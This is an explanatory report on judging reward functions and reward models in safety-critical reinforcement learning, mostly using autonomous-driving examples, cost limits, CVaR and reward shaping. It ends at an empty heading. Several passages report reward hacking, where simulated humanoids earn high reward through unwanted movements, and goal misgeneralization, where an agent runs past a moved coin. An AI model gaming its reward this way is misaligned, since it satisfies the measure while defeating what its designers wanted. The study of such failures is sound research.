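# Evaluating reward functions and reward models in safety-critical reinforcement learning

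## What does it mean to evaluate a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward later. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, control robot arms, drive simulated cars and answer questions in conversation. They write the reward themselves or collect data from which a computer derives it. Training then reinforces whatever behaviour earns the most reward, including behaviour that nobody had in mind. Evaluating a reward means finding out how well the behaviour it favours matches the behaviour people want, if possible before anyone's safety depends on how the program behaves.

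### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which divides time into steps. At each step the program is in some state, which describes its situation. For a car, the state includes its position, its speed and the traffic around it. The program takes an action, such as braking. The environment then moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance, and the program receives a reward. The policy is the rule the program uses to choose an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and it may assign probabilities to several actions instead of choosing one. The sequence of states and actions in one run of the policy is called a trajectory.

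The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards discounted where the designers use a discount. In the standard form, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, also use, the return of a trajectory τ is

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. The discount γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full. At γ = 0.99 a penalty of 50 that falls 100 steps ahead counts as only about 18, so the choice of discount can change which of two trajectories comes out ahead even when the rewards stay the same. For tasks with a definite end, such as a drive, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, take the undiscounted sum as the correct statement of the problem. Nearly all the driving papers they reviewed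 nonetheless discount future rewards during training, because it helps the learning.

Because each step involves chance, one policy can produce many different trajectories. Researchers therefore compare policies by expected return, the average of G(τ) over all the trajectories a policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return. This approach rests on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that we can express any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the hypothesis, even if it is true, does not provide a way to find that reward.

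### Three trips by car

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a car that has only three possible trips, a simplification of a test that Knox and colleagues devised. The car can reach its destination safely (a return of 10), stay parked (0), or crash (-50). Ranked individually by return, the trips are in the order that almost anyone would choose: success, then parking, then the crash.

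Now take a policy that succeeds in 90% of its trips and crashes in the other 10%. Its expected return is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (-50) = 9 - 5 = 4

which is more than the 0 for staying parked. Given a choice between the two, a learning algorithm that does its job perfectly will send the car out to crash once in every ten trips. Muslimani and colleagues presume that a person would rather leave the car where it is, and it is hard to disagree. The reward puts every single trip in the right order and still gets the gamble wrong, because the three returns also fix, without anyone having decided it, how much risk of a crash is acceptable.

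The example makes the meaning of "evaluate" more exact. Any reward, together with its discount, ranks policies by expected return, and the people concerned have their own ranking. Muslimani and colleagues use the term reward alignment for the extent to which the first ranking preserves the second. Alignment can be partial. In the example, the three trips and the gamble allow six pairwise comparisons, and the reward's ranking differs from the person's on one of them.

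The true reward would express exactly what the people concerned want. It is rarely available, and Gleave and colleagues note that comparing a reward with it is seldom possible outside benchmarks. Training uses a proxy reward instead, and the car's 10, 0 and -50 are best read as a proxy. Suppose, for illustration, that the true reward set the crash at -1,000 and left the other two returns unchanged. The policy that crashes in a tenth of its trips would then have a true expected return of 9 - 100 = -91. If that policy and parking were the only two options, training on the proxy would select the worse one, whose true expected return is 91 lower. This difference is the regret, which is the true return that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy.

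The proxy can still lead to a good car. A policy that never crashed would earn 10 under either reward, and if the learning algorithm could find one, that policy would be best under both. The error in the proxy causes harm only when the available policies are imperfect, as they realistically are in driving. A good result in an easy test is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the reward.

### Written rewards and learned rewards

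In this report, a reward function is any rule that gives a number to each step or outcome. Unless we call it "learned", it was written by people, as the car's was. The rule can be a formula over speed and distance. For language models, it is often a program that checks an answer, for instance by running a unit test on code the model wrote.

Many goals can't be handled this way. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or considerate driving, but people can usually say which of two examples they prefer. A reward model is a reward function learned from data, most often from such comparisons. The early recipe for chat assistants relied on one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, fitted a reward model to comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, then trained the language model to score well on it using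 another 31,000 prompts.

The step from comparisons to numbers usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. According to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. Its original use was to rate competitors from the results of their games. Each item gets a score, and the difference between two scores fixes the probability that one item wins. For two answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B),

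P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(A) - r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that a person chooses A. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B.

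The formula has two limits. It depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. It also assumes that the choices reflect one consistent ranking. Fang and colleagues explain that no set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

How far we can rely on the size of a score is less settled. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That seems right for picking the best of several answers, but it fails for gambles, as the car example shows. Suppose 99 people in 100 prefer arriving to staying parked, and 99 in 100 prefer staying parked to crashing. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices puts a gap of about 4.6 between arriving and parking, and the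 same gap between parking and crashing. With parking at 0, a successful trip scores 4.6 and a crash -4.6, so the policy that crashes in a tenth of its trips has an expected score of 3.7, higher than staying parked. The gaps reflect how consistently people choose one trip over another, not how much worse a crash is, so a model fitted only to comparisons of single trips can repeat the error of the hand-written reward or make a larger one.

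A reward model can also be wrong about outcomes unlike those in its training data, and optimisation tends to steer a policy towards such outcomes.

### Reward, learning algorithm or policy

Suppose engineers train the car, test it on the road, and find that it never leaves its parking space. At least three faults would produce this result.

The reward may be wrong. For example, the collision detector that triggers the -50 penalty might also fire when the car hits a pothole, which happens on one trip in four. Careful driving then earns 0.75 × 10 - 0.25 × 50 = -5 on average, so standing still is the best policy under the reward as written.

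A learning algorithm can also fail to optimise a sound reward. A beginner that crashes on half its trips averages 5 - 25 = -20 per trip. Standing still earns 0, which is better than anything the learner has tried so far, so it may settle on standing still even though a competent driver would earn close to 10. Knox and colleagues discuss this problem and suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

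It is also possible that both worked correctly and the problem is in the trained policy. If every training trip began at a barrier, the policy may have learned to set off when the barrier rises. It earned nearly 10 in training, but it waits on a street without a barrier.

An observer would see the same motionless car in all three cases, but each case needs a different repair. The first needs a better detector, the second a better start to training, and the third more varied training trips. Changing the reward in the second or third case could well do harm, because the reward already states the task correctly and the fault lies elsewhere.

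The common way to evaluate a reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. They show that this method can make a good reward look bad when the learning algorithm fails to optimise it, and a bad reward look good when the test doesn't cover its errors. For example, a user may rank three states A, B, C while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy goes to A, as the user wants, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unavailable, the policy goes to C, the state the user likes least.

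Published work often doesn't show whether bad behaviour comes from the reward or from the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight driving papers whose rewards mixed the measurement of outcomes with hints about how to drive. Most of these papers compared trained policies by measures other than return, so frequent collisions could mean either that the reward permitted them or that the algorithm optimised poorly. Reporting the return alongside the behaviour would help a good deal, because a high return for bad driving suggests a problem with the reward, while a low return suggests a problem with the learning.

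Another way to separate faults in the reward from faults in the learning algorithm is to score policies written by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of methods that design rewards automatically, examined 67 learned policies on tasks in which a simulated humanoid should walk or crawl. Nine of the policies earned more than 75% of the reward that came with the task, and human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. Because learning algorithms sometimes find strange solutions, the study also tested two hand-written policies, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place. These earned a comparable reward with no learning algorithm involved, so the fault had to lie in the reward. There were only two raters, and both co-wrote the paper, but the result for the hand-written policies doesn't depend on their ratings. Researchers use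 the term reward hacking for high reward earned by behaviour that the designers did not want.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides the clearest evidence that a policy can fail under a correct reward. In one video game, the learner was rewarded for collecting a coin and for nothing else, and in training the coin was usually at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the policy ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in several other kinds of system. One could blame the learning algorithm here too, since it settled on one of several policies that all did well in training. But neither checking the return in training nor reading the reward would have exposed the problem.

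Language models add other possible causes of failure. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few graphics processors, includes a guide that matches symptoms to first checks. When the reward stays at zero, the code that extracts the answer from the model's text is among the first things to check. When the reward rises while test results fall, the guide recommends examining the parts of the reward and auditing the behaviour. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. These runs come from a single author, so they provide little evidence of how often each fault occurs elsewhere.

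### What makes a use safety-critical

A use is safety-critical if a single failure can cause death, injury or other severe harm. Engineering definitions are somewhat wider. Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* includes significant damage to property or the environment, and *SWE-205*, in NASA's software engineering handbook, adds mission failure. NASA also counts software that only detects or limits a hazard. By that standard, a learned policy that only decides when to sound a patient-monitoring alarm is also safety-critical.

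In reinforcement learning, safety requirements must be built into the reward or enforced by a safeguard outside the learning. *RL-STPA* (2026), which presents a hazard analysis method for such systems, notes that the reward function implicitly defines all objectives, including safety. In driving, the failure is a crash, and the three trips showed earlier how a reward can trade crashes against successful journeys. In robotics, the failure may be excessive force. One policy in the *Bird's-Eye View* benchmark scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

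*HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency care, tries to prevent good work from offsetting a safety-critical error. The reward for each case is the share of criteria the model meets, but it falls to zero if the model misses any criterion marked as safety-critical. Models often met 10 of 11 criteria and scored zero, where a plain average would have given them 0.91. This rule works only within a single case. Good work on other cases can still offset the error, because training maximises the expected reward. A policy that handles nine patients perfectly and makes a safety-critical error with the tenth averages 0.9, while a policy that is safe with all ten and meets 80% of the criteria each time averages only 0.8.

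## Why is a safe reward hard to write down?

HealthCraft's rule stops good work from offsetting a dangerous error within one case, but someone still had to decide which errors count as dangerous. Every reward contains decisions like this. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the numbers in a reward get their meaning only from the preferences they encode. Whoever writes a crash penalty therefore needs to know which risks people would accept.

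### Many aims in one number

According to Knox and colleagues, a driving reward has to cover progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The designers must measure each of these and then combine them. Even progress is awkward to measure. Suppose the reward is the share of the route covered. A car that always stops halfway averages 0.5, and so does a car that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. For their own commutes, Knox and colleagues would rather have the car that cancels. Breaking the law is even harder to score, because the penalties include fines, hours in court and perhaps time in prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another.

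Designers commonly combine the measurements in a weighted sum,

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x measures one outcome and each w sets how much it counts. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose fitting the weights by asking a person to compare pairs of invented trajectories. Each answer rules out part of the remaining range of weights, and the number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of outcomes. Good weights can't rescue a poor measurement, though. In one of Shi and Knox's examples, peak acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) stand in for collisions. A car that brakes hard for a child scores badly on both, while a car that clips a cyclist may barely register. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, find a similar conflict in published driving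 rewards, where a comfort penalty on hard braking can work against safety.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, which removes the need for weights. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure meant for pricing small reductions in the risk of death. Under a reward in dollars, a trip with a net benefit of $20 would be worth making as long as the risk of killing someone stayed below about 1 in 580,000. Many people would object to that threshold, but a reward in dollars at least makes it visible. A hand-tuned collision penalty implies a similar threshold, which usually nobody has calculated.

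### Disagreement and delay

People also want different things from the same drive. A fast route past a school benefits the passenger but puts the children on the pavement at risk. Knox and colleagues list manufacturers, regulators and local residents among the stakeholders, and they found no research on how to measure how well a reward serves such a group. Someone has to decide how much the children's preferences count against the passenger's, and collecting more comparisons doesn't settle that. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) add that the engineers who set the trade-off are mostly neither ethicists nor lawyers, that they may not bear responsibility for the result, and that priorities are likely to change while the system is in use.

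A safe reward is also hard to write because much of the value of a drive becomes clear only at the end, long after the decisions that produced it. At ten decisions a second, a crash one minute ahead is 600 steps away, and a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks its penalty to almost nothing. Removing the discount restores the full penalty, but the learning algorithm must then identify which of the 600 decisions caused the crash. Designers are therefore tempted to add reward shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane, which gives quicker feedback but rewards a way of driving instead of its result.

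### Harms that are missing or rare

If the designers leave a harm out of the reward, the resulting policy may cause any amount of that harm in exchange for a small gain in something the reward does count. Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for arriving, subtracts 0.01 for each second and penalises collisions. Passing a cyclist with about 10 cm to spare saves three seconds, which raises the reward by 0.03. Unless the car sometimes hits the cyclist in training, nothing in the reward discourages such close passes.

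A reward function can also include a harm but represent it too crudely. Abouelazm and colleagues note that the simplest collision penalty is the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. One published alternative multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the speed in metres per second. The multiplier is 1.5 at 1 metre per second and 225.5 at 15 metres per second. This accounts for speed, but hitting a wall still incurs the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at the same speed.

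An ordinary reward scores what happens, so it is hard to write one for a precaution about what could happen. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of telling a robot that it should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. In a known building, the designers could list every place from which return is impossible and penalise entering it, but the list would be wrong if someone then locked a door. Skalse and Abate prove that a suitable reward exists for each particular environment but that, apart from trivial cases, no single reward works in all of them.

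It is hard to choose a penalty for rare accidents, even when everyone agrees that they matter. If a crash happens once in 100,000 trips and carries a penalty of 1,000, it lowers the average return by only 0.01, and ordinary variation in journey times would hide a change that small. Designers often tune a reward by trial and error until the behaviour looks right, but a run of 10,000 training trips would contain no crash about 90% of the time. In those runs, penalties of 100 and 100,000 would produce exactly the same data. Setting an enormous penalty can stop the car from driving at all. With a penalty of 10 million, the expected loss is 100 per trip, so a car that receives 10 for arriving would maximise its return by staying parked.

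### How an average hides a catastrophe

Even a reward that includes the catastrophe can rank policies badly, as with the three car trips, and the error is harder to see when the catastrophe is rare. Suppose policy A has a return of 11 on 999 runs in 1,000 and a return of -1,000 on the remaining one. Policy B has a return of 9.9 every time. The expected return of A is

0.999 × 11 + 0.001 × (-1,000) = 10.989 - 1 = 9.989

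which is slightly more than 9.9, so training would favour A. The average over the worst 1% of runs looks very different. For A, the worst ten runs in 1,000 are one catastrophe and nine ordinary successes, with an average of (-1,000 + 99) / 10 = -90.1. For B it is still 9.9.

Whether A is the worse policy depends on what the -1,000 stands for. If it is a lost parcel, A may be a sensible choice. If it is a death, few people would accept it for an extra 1.1 on the other runs, and the penalty was too small. Any loss above 1,089 would have put B ahead, so a penalty of 1,100 instead of 1,000 would have reversed the ranking. Testing may not reveal the problem, because 1,000 runs of A have a 37% chance of containing no catastrophe, in which case A would appear to earn 11 every time.

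### Limits on cost

Designers can instead take the harm out of the reward and put a limit on it. A constrained Markov decision process has a reward r and a separate cost c, which measures harm at each step. The task is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, usually discounted as well, and d is the limit. To apply this to the example, let a catastrophic run earn 0 and have a cost of 1. Policy A then has an expected return of 10.989 and an expected cost of 0.001, while B has 9.9 and 0. A limit of 0.0005 rules A out.

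The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the limit back into a penalty and let the algorithm find its size. The penalty is called the Lagrange multiplier, λ (lambda), and the problem becomes

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J_r(π) - λ(J_c(π) - d)

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r - λc. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, which rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) interprets λ as the price of violating the constraint. In the example, training starts with A, whose cost is above the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1,089, B becomes the better policy. B's cost is below the limit, so λ falls until A is the better policy again.

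The best solution under this limit is to toss a coin before each run and use A on heads and B on tails. This policy has an expected cost of exactly 0.0005 and an expected return of 10.44, which is higher than B's. The survey notes that a constrained problem can require random mixtures of this kind. Designers who chose 0.0005 to exclude A would therefore get A half the time. An algorithm that maximises return will incur as much expected cost as the limit allows if doing so increases return.

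The designers still have to choose the cost and the limit. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions two options for the cost: a signal that the system is in an unsafe state, or a measure of its distance from the boundary. The constraint doesn't limit any harm that the cost leaves out, so designers can miss a harm here just as they can in the reward. If the cost measures severity, a cost of 100 on one run in 1,000 counts the same toward the limit as a cost of 0.1 on every run. In the standard form, the limit applies only to the final policy. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) states a stricter version in which every policy used during training must satisfy the limit, which matters if the system trains on a real road.

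In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) object that these methods bound only the expected cost, and they aim instead for safety at every moment. Designers supply a safety margin, a number that is negative in states that count as failures. The algorithm estimates how small the margin could become under the current policy with the worst possible disturbances, such as pushes, and uses the estimate to cap the value of further reward. In theory, the policy it converges to never leaves the set of safe states. In experiments with neural networks, violations were close to zero. The guarantee depends on the margin including the right failures and on the disturbances being no worse than the designers allowed for. It also doesn't cover states from which no policy could avoid failure.

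### Measures of the worst runs

Another approach keeps the single reward and changes how it is averaged. The average over the worst 1% of runs is an example of conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a share α (alpha) of the worst runs and a return G,

CVaR(α) = max over c of [c - E[max(c - G, 0)] / α]

where E means the expected value and c is a threshold. The formula charges for the average shortfall below the threshold, magnified by 1/α. For policy A at α = 0.01, the best threshold is 11. The return falls short of it by 1,011 with probability 0.001, which gives 11 - 1.011 / 0.01 = -90.1, as before.

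Someone has to choose α, and any fixed α can miss accidents that are rare enough. If the catastrophe in A happened once in 100,000 runs, A's CVaR at 1% would be 11 - 0.01011 / 0.01 = 9.989. This equals A's earlier plain average and again puts A ahead of B. A smaller α would catch the rarer accident, but estimating CVaR would then take far more runs. CVaR also can't correct a reward that omits the harm. The disastrous run would then score 11 like the others, and A's CVaR would be 11 at every α.

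### Several rewards at once

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards for speed, safety and comfort separate, as a list of numbers. Knox and colleagues point out that designers can then choose the weight of each reward after training and adjust it when, say, the price of fuel changes. Vamplew and colleagues argue that separate scores also make it easier to explain a decision and to review it after an accident.

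Eventually, though, a rule must turn the list into a choice. With a weighted sum, there may be no weights that select a compromise. Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy always totals 4, while the better of the other two totals at least 5. A rule that picks the policy whose lower score is highest would select the third. But if that rule is applied to expected scores, it would instead select a coin toss between the first two policies, which averages 5 on each score, even though every ride would be either slow or uncomfortable. The designers have to specify whether they want a good balance on average or on every ride.

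A lexicographic rule ranks the objectives strictly, so comfort matters only when choosing between equally safe policies. Taken literally, this rule keeps a car parked, because any movement adds some risk. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a driving system that avoids this problem with a threshold for each objective, which the designers must tune by hand. They recommend Rulebooks as an alternative without thresholds. Rulebooks rank traffic and safety rules by priority and compare trajectories by the rules they break. The priorities still have to come from people or from data about people.

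### Can one number express every goal?

None of this would be necessary if a good enough single reward always existed. The reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton put forward, says that it does. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a reward based only on the latest step can represent those preferences exactly when five conditions hold:

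- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step t before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which depends only on t.

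The last condition is the new one, and the others come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. Together they give a value u for each history that satisfies

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

which is the familiar discounted sum, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

Some safety goals violate these conditions. A person who would accept no risk of death, however small, to arrive a minute earlier violates continuity, although hardly any driver follows that rule. Cost limits violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with an example much like the coin toss above. Under a limit of 0.0005, B is preferable to A, but a coin toss between A and B is preferable to a toss between B and B, which is just B. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that this counts against the limit, because if A is too dangerous to use, using it half the time is a strange compromise.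 That seems right about limits on expected cost, but it is less convincing as a reply to people who want a limit because they can't agree on how to trade safety against other goals.

Other goals fail because the reward can't depend on past actions that the state doesn't record. Suppose a hospital robot passes two junctions on every run. Keeping left at both is fine, and so is keeping right at both, but switching sides confuses people. If L₁ and R₁ are the rewards for going left or right at the first junction, and L₂ and R₂ are those for the second, then L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂ must each be greater than both L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. This is impossible because the two acceptable totals add up to the same sum as the two unacceptable ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such tasks exist and provides efficient algorithms that check whether a given task has a suitable reward.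 This example is easy to fix by including the first choice in the state and rewarding the robot for repeating it.

Risk aversion raises the same difficulty, because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how the run has gone so far. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discounts of at least 0.5, if two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns differ only in scale and by a constant. Changing the step rewards therefore cannot make large gains count for proportionately less, which the standard formulas for risk aversion require. Bowling and colleagues show, in an example that penalizes variance, that adding information about past rewards to the state can overcome the problem. How much the hypothesis covers thus depends partly on what the designers include in the state.

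Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and that a single number can represent combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted sums exclude some compromises, that no single number can represent a lexicographic order, and that people may be unable to design a suitable reward even where one exists. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting goals that are incomparable, which is an objection to the completeness axiom. Having many goals is not in itself an objection to the hypothesis. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which is also critical of the hypothesis, concedes that a fixed formula can merge several drives into one number and that the state can absorb weights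 that change with context.

The disagreement is partly about what it means for a reward to express a goal. One standard requires only that the desired policy earn the most reward. Skalse and Abate show that some reward meets this standard for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. A stricter standard requires the reward to rank all the imperfect policies correctly too. They prove that, under this standard, a single reward can replace several separate rewards only when the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. It therefore cannot express cost limits, lexicographic orders or max-min rules, except in degenerate cases. The stricter standard is more relevant to safety because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy.

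## How can a hand-written reward be checked before training?

A designer can learn a lot about how a reward ranks imperfect behaviour without training anything, by calculating the returns of imagined trips and comparing them with what people would prefer. Knox and colleagues based eight sanity checks on this idea and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020, of which they studied 10 closely. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is a warning that calls for a closer look.

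| Check | What counts as a failure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | Flaw |
| 2. Preference order | A trip that people agree is worse has the higher return | Flaw |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving beats parking at a crash rate people would not accept | Flaw |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour that a policy can learn raises the return | Flaw |
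| 5. Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no term in the reward | Warning |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome | Warning |
| 7. Trial and error | The designers tuned the reward until the trained policy looked right | Warning |
| 8. Incomplete description | The designers do not state the full reward, discount, time step and ending conditions | Warning |

### A crash or a parked car

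The preference check is the easiest to carry out. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the parked car. The researchers could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashes the higher return.

One of the seven was a reward for driving through a roundabout. At its best speed of 5 metres per second, the car earns 5 per step, less 0.1 for the time taken, with ten steps to the second. A collision costs 10, about as much as the car earns in a fifth of a second. A car that crashes halfway has driven for 125 steps, so its return is

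125 × 4.9 - 10 - 1 = 601.5

where the final 1 is a penalty for leaving the lane. The parked car loses 0.1 per step until the 50-second time limit and ends with -50. The collision penalty looks large beside the reward for one step, but the return adds up hundreds of steps.

Other pairs of trips reveal other faults. Abouelazm and colleagues discuss a car stuck behind an obstacle, where the growing penalty for lost time can exceed the penalty for a crash. The roundabout reward penalized ten seconds of waiting as much as the collision. A single wrongly ordered pair proves that the reward is flawed but doesn't show how badly. The metrics in the next section are meant to measure the severity over many comparisons.

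### How many crashes would still be worth it?

The two rewards that passed the preference check could still allow far too much risk. To find out how much, the designer looks for the indifference point, the probability of success p at which setting off is exactly as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 - p) × G(crash)

The three car trips have returns of 10 for driving without a crash, 0 for parking and -50 for crashing. If p is the probability of driving without a crash, driving and parking have the same expected return when 10p - 50(1 - p) = 0, which gives p = 5/6. The reward therefore favors driving over parking as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash.

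Crashes per trip are hard to compare with human driving, so Knox and colleagues convert the result into distance. At the indifference point there are p/(1 - p) = 5 successful trips for each crash, and the trip with the crash covers half the route. For trips of 10 km, that makes

(5 + 0.5) × 10 = 55 km per crash.

For comparison, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) cites an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers, and 24,800 km per crash for driving in San Francisco.

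The same calculation can be used to find the crash return that a chosen crash rate requires. A designer may want driving to have a higher return than parking only if the car crashes less than once per million km. At that threshold, there are 99,999.5 successful 10 km trips for each crash, so the crash return must be -10 × 99,999.5, or about -1,000,000. The original -50 is too small by a factor of 20,000.

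The two rewards that had passed the preference check did little better than the three-trip car. One, for crossing an intersection, had returns of 0.8 for success, -1 for standing still and -10.1 for a crash. Its indifference point is also close to one crash in six trips, and since a crossing is only about 20 metres long, that is one crash every 0.11 km. The other came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and uses the penalty described earlier that grows with the square of the speed. Its returns were about -31 for success, -120 for standing still and -2,342 for a crash, which works out at 1.02 km per crash. (The article prints -515.71 for the crash, apparently a slip, since both the formula and the published result fit -2,342.)

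LeTS-Drive's reward was the most cautious of the nine. Knox and colleagues estimated that it would still have given a higher return to driving than to parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

These figures are rough. Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths for several papers, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which they say should not be judged by real-road standards. The distance also depends on trip length. The returns of 10, 0 and -50 give 55 km per crash on 10 km trips but only 5.5 km on 1 km trips. Still, a factor of 2,000 leaves room for large errors in the assumptions.

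### Hints about how to drive

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. The shaping gave cars positive reward for overtaking or keeping their distance, and penalised them for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane and, in one case, having the turn signal on. It is easy to think of situations where such incentives are bad. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The designers of one racing system acknowledged that their car missed the best line because it always tried to stay in the centre of the track, which the reward encouraged.

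There is a form of shaping that avoids this. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed giving each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising the state is. When the system moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. Along a trajectory, each potential is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so everything cancels except the two ends:

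F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) - Φ(s₀)

Here s₀ is the first state and s_T is the state after T steps. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why this leaves the best policy unchanged. The policy does not affect the starting state, and in an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the s_T term goes to zero as T grows. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount. In a task that ends, designers must set the potential to zero in all terminal states, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

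The three car trips show why the potential must be set to zero when an episode ends. Suppose the potential is minus the number of kilometres left on a 10 km trip, with no discount. A car that arrives collects 10 in shaping reward along the way. A car that crashes halfway collects 5 before the crash and another 5 when its potential rises from -5 to zero. A parked car collects 10 when time runs out. Shaping therefore adds 10 to every return, giving 20 for arriving, 10 for parking and -40 for crashing, and driving still breaks even with parking when one trip in six ends in a crash. If the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, the crashed car collects only 5 and the parked car nothing, so the returns are 20 for arriving, 0 for parking and -45 for crashing. Driving then beats parking until almost one trip in three ends in a crash.

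Loops are also harmless. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common statement about them: individual steps around a loop can give a positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping. For example, with a discount of 0.99, a car parked 10 km from its destination receives a shaping reward of 0.1 per step. Over an endless run, the discounted sum is 10, the same total the car would receive by driving to its destination.

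*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that potential-based shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. This matters for safety because it preserves the ranking of imperfect policies and the amount of risk the reward allows. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling the reward, no other shaping that depends only on the transition can guarantee the same best policies in every environment. A badly chosen potential can still slow learning, and no potential can correct a true reward that is itself wrong.

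### Loopholes and warnings

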